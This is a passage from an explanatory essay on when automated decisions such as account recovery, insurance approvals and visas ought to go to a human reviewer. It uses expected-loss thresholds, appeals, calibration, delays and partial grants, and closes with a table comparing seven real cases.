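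The same reasoning applies to the account request at 0.90, where granting or denying it immediately has an expected loss of 90. Suppose the platform instead holds the request for two days and writes to the address on file. The delay causes a genuine owner a loss of 10. If the request came from an impostor, the real owner sees the message and objects 80% of the time. The platform grants the request if nobody objects. The expected loss is then 27, made up of 9 for the delay and 18 for the impostors who still get through.

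If nobody reads the old mailbox, the loss is 99, which is worse than deciding at once. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the general point that delay has no value unless the decision-maker learns something from it. It also gives climate policy as an example where waiting can itself do irreversible damage. Waiting can similarly harm a patient who loses strength while an insurer considers a request. Caution about irreversible harm is therefore not always a reason to refuse, because refusing can also cause irreversible harm.

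#### Attackers

Fraudsters look for whatever the software grants, so the probability that a given request is legitimate can change. Suppose 99% of recovery requests are legitimate, and the software correctly gives one request a 0.995 probability of being legitimate. Then instructions for an attack spread online, and the legitimate share falls to 80%. Elkan's formula for a changed mix of cases gives the same request a probability of about 0.89, which is below the threshold for a grant. The true probability would probably be lower still, because the formula assumes that fraudulent requests look the same as before, while attackers copy the requests that succeed.

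For the same reason, a false grant can cause harm beyond its own case. An attacker who steals one account may learn a method that works on thousands of others. An organisation should include that risk in *G* or stop automatic grants when it sees a sudden rise in similar requests.

#### Absent third parties

The person harmed by a false grant may not know that anyone made a request and isn't there to object, so the organisation has to account for that person's loss itself. If a platform counts only its own loss of 50 from cleaning up after a stolen account, its threshold is 50 / 150, or 0.33, and it will hand over accounts to people who are more likely than not to be impostors. Counting the owner's loss as well raises the threshold back to 0.90.

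#### Rights

Adding up costs can also justify treating a few people very badly if it saves everyone else a little. Many legal systems don't allow that for certain decisions. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required officials to offer a hearing before stopping a person's welfare payments. Officials can't skip the hearing in a particular case by showing that it would cost more than it was worth. Bellovin notes in *Contestability* that the US Constitution or a statute often requires a way to challenge a government decision.

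A cost formula can still be useful within such limits. Lonkar proposes that a document-reading system must stay within a separate limit for each critical kind of error before anyone considers its overall score, so good results elsewhere can't make up for a failure. A platform could likewise set a maximum rate of false bans for every language, and then choose the lowest-cost design that meets it.

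### A person for every denial

The approve-only rules for US health insurance and Canadian visitor visas require a person to make every refusal of the kind they cover. The strongest reason for this is that a false denial can do more harm than a false grant. Suppose a false denial does 900 units of harm and a false grant does 100, as might be roughly true of nursing care after an operation. With the same reviewer as before, software should grant requests whose probability of being valid is above 0.47 and refuse only those below 0.02. People would then review nearly all the likely denials, which is close to what the approve-only rules require.

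The rule works badly when wrongly granting a request does more harm than wrongly refusing it. In the account example, automatically refusing a request at 0.30 has an expected loss of 30, while review has a loss of 71, mostly because the reviewer sometimes lets an impostor in. Real reviewers probably do better on obvious cases, but this reviewer would have to err less than 4% of the time for review to have the lower loss. The rule would also let software grant a request at 0.95 without any check, although review would help there.

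*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* also argues that people often can't provide the oversight a policy promises. That objection applies to any design that relies on human reviewers, but especially to a rule requiring human review of every denial, because it creates the most work. Platforms close enormous numbers of spam accounts, so under such a rule reviewers would have almost no time for each case.

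Having a person review every denial is sensible when granting a request harms only whoever pays for it and there are few enough denials to read properly.

### A person for every irreversible act

An organisation could instead require a person whenever an error would be hard to undo, whether the decision is a grant or a denial. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning somewhat supports this rule, although they were writing about the environment. The rule would cover a password reset that exposes private messages, an operation to implant a device and the permanent deletion of an account. Software could still suspend an account for an hour or approve a refundable payment.

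This rule handles the account example better than a rule about denials, because it puts a check on the dangerous grants.

Its weakness is that almost no error can be fully reversed. A seller whose page is down for a day never gets that day's sales back, and a shop can't recover a $3 parcel sent to a thief. If a person had to review every such loss at $5 per case, the review would cost more than the parcel. The organisation should therefore estimate how much harm would remain after the best available correction, and require human review only when that harm exceeds a set amount. Canada's impact levels work in a similar way, but they apply to whole systems rather than single decisions.

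Sending an irreversible decision to a person doesn't always help, either. A reviewer who sees the same two email addresses as the software may have no better idea who owns the account. Sending a message to the old address could reveal more than a human review would.

### A person on appeal only

A third approach is to let software make the first decision and give people a right to challenge it. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal principle that people are owed fair procedures. They want this right in addition to rules for whole systems, such as audits. They don't argue that first decisions should be automatic, so a law could adopt their right and still require a person to be involved in the first decision.

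One model studied is the US law on disputed credit card charges, which lets a cardholder withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates. The cardholder therefore doesn't have to pay first and recover the money later. On platforms, by contrast, an account usually stays closed during the appeal.

A right to contest can also help people who don't use it. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that one challenge can uncover an error that affects many cases, as a challenge to Michigan's wage averaging might have done.

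The main weakness of appeals is that many wrongly refused people never file one. In the earlier example, appeals reduced the harm of a false denial from 100 to 68. Raising the success rate of justified appeals from 80% to 95% would reduce it only to 62, while raising the share of wrongly refused people who appeal from 50% to 90% would reduce it to about 42. To improve appeals, an organisation should probably work first on clear notices and a simple form.

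Unequal use of appeals can also create new errors, as an example in Psyche's essay suggests. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its final exams and estimated 175,000 students' grades partly from historical data, and students could not appeal the use of that data. If it had allowed such appeals and mostly wealthy families had used them, reviewers might have raised some low grades that were correct. Free help with appeals and checks of randomly chosen cases would reduce that risk without taking the appeal away.

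An appeal-only design also does nothing for the victim of a false grant, unless the organisation treats that person as someone entitled to object.

### A well-calibrated machine instead of a person

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) rejects a general right to have a person decide. He concludes that no argument from accuracy, participation, reasoned decisions or wider social effects justifies it. He would replace it with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises the aim as better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

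Huq takes up the opposing intuition through the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. Huq replies that a policy has to account for all the errors in the system. An official who corrects a mistake like Taylor's may also approve people whom the software rightly refused, and correcting cases one at a time can delay repairs to the software.

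He also argues that machines should not decide when there is no good measure of what they are meant to predict, as with some evaluations of employees, or when the decision requires a moral judgement. Solove and Matsumi (2024) would probably restrict machines further. They argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms may never handle, and that relying on quantifiable data changes the nature of the decision. They agree, though, that people often review algorithms' output badly.

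The formulas above depend heavily on calibration, which means, for example, that about 900 of every 1,000 requests the software scores at 0.90 are legitimate. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) explains that fixed thresholds can't guarantee error rates when the scores are overconfident. If requests scored at 0.99 are legitimate only 95% of the time, granting them automatically has an expected loss of 45, not 9, and a person should have reviewed them.

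But calibration is not enough. If 90% of requests are legitimate, software that gives every request a score of 0.90 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell an owner from a thief. Even good software can be calibrated on average and wrong about someone whose decisive evidence isn't in the file, such as an owner who has a warning about a strange login. Huq would answer that the designers should add that information. They should do so for common problems, but they can't anticipate every fact a person might bring.

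Huq's proposal also needs people, because someone has to audit the scores. His strongest point is that these audits often do more good than adding a human sign-off to each decision, but they don't remove the need for individual appeals.

### Delay, notice and partial grants

Human review is only one way to reduce the harm of an error. Several cheaper measures change *G* or *D*, or bring in new information.

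A waiting period with notice to the affected party is the most promising option for account recovery, because the notice reaches the one person who knows whether the request is genuine. It can go wrong if a thief already controls the old mailbox and objects to the real owner's request. Two people then claim the same account, and someone needs to examine the evidence. Such conflicts are a good use of reviewers' time because the software can't resolve them.

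do Nascimento, in *The human-review queue is the next digital divide*, proposes a different kind of pause. When a public agency's software sends a case to a person, any harmful consequence should normally wait until that person has looked at it. A benefit would continue, and a deadline would stop running. He allows exceptions for public safety. The agency may pay some people who turn out not to be entitled, and it may not get the money back, but it no longer makes claimants pay for its own uncertainty.

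This protects people who already receive a benefit. A new applicant receives nothing while the case is pending, so to them the pause is hard to distinguish from a refusal. Do Nascimento therefore also wants agencies to publish waiting times for the slowest tenth of cases as well as the typical one, and to limit how long a case can stay in the queue.

Partial grants also limit the damage. A platform could let someone back into an account but hide old messages and block changes to the username for a week. Suppose this reduces the loss from a false grant from 900 to 200 but inconveniences a genuine owner, for a loss of 10. If the probability that the claimant is the owner is 0.90, the expected loss is 29, compared with 90 for a full grant. An insurer could similarly approve ten days of nursing care at once and have a clinician decide on the rest before those days run out. If nobody makes that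 decision in time, the remaining care is in effect denied.

An organisation can also accept an applicant on a condition, such as supplying a document. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) models this choice and finds that conditional offers are best for applicants in the middle, for whom neither acceptance nor rejection is clearly right. It also finds that the organisation may gain by imposing conditions on some people it would previously have accepted outright, so conditional offers that seem to help rejected applicants can make things harder for others.

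Being able to revoke a grant is useful if the organisation is likely to discover the error in time, which is more likely with travel permits than with password resets. If revoking access undoes a third of the harm, *G* falls from 900 to 600 and the threshold from 0.90 to 0.86, so the software can reasonably approve more people. Appeals have the opposite effect, since they make it reasonable to refuse more people.

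### The seven cases compared

The Instagram recovery tool stands out in the table because it automated the decision whose errors were harder to undo, with no sign that a person checked it first. In several other cases, which error is worse depends on the individual, so a rule that assigns human review based only on whether the answer was yes or no will sometimes send the wrong decisions to a person.

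| Case | What software could decide | Error that was harder to undo | Who could contest it | Where a human stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram account recovery | Grants of password resets | False grant, which exposed private messages | Owners had no formal appeal against the reset | No sign of one before the reset |
| Meta's account bans | Bans, and possibly rejections of appeals | Varies: a closed business account, or serious abuse left online | The banned user, sometimes only once | A promised "key role" in appeals |
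| Digital Services Act complaints | First decisions to remove posts or leave them up | Varies: lost trade, or harm from a post left up | The user who posted, or the person who reported the post | Qualified staff must supervise complaint decisions |
| Out-of-court dispute bodies | The platform's original decision | Varies, and long delays make either error worse | Users and people who report posts | Staff of the dispute body, if the platform sends the material |
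| GDPR Article 22 | Significant decisions in either direction, if an exception applies | Varies: a lost job, or a loan in a victim's name | The person whom the decision concerns | At the first decision, or on request under the contract and consent exceptions |
| US health insurance under approve-only rules | Approvals | Usually a false denial, but a false grant for unneeded surgery | The patient or doctor | Before a refusal on medical grounds |
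| Canadian visitor visas | Approval of eligibility only | Often a false denial, if the visitor misses a birth or wedding | The refused applicant, by asking the department to reconsider or going to court | At every refusal and every final decision |
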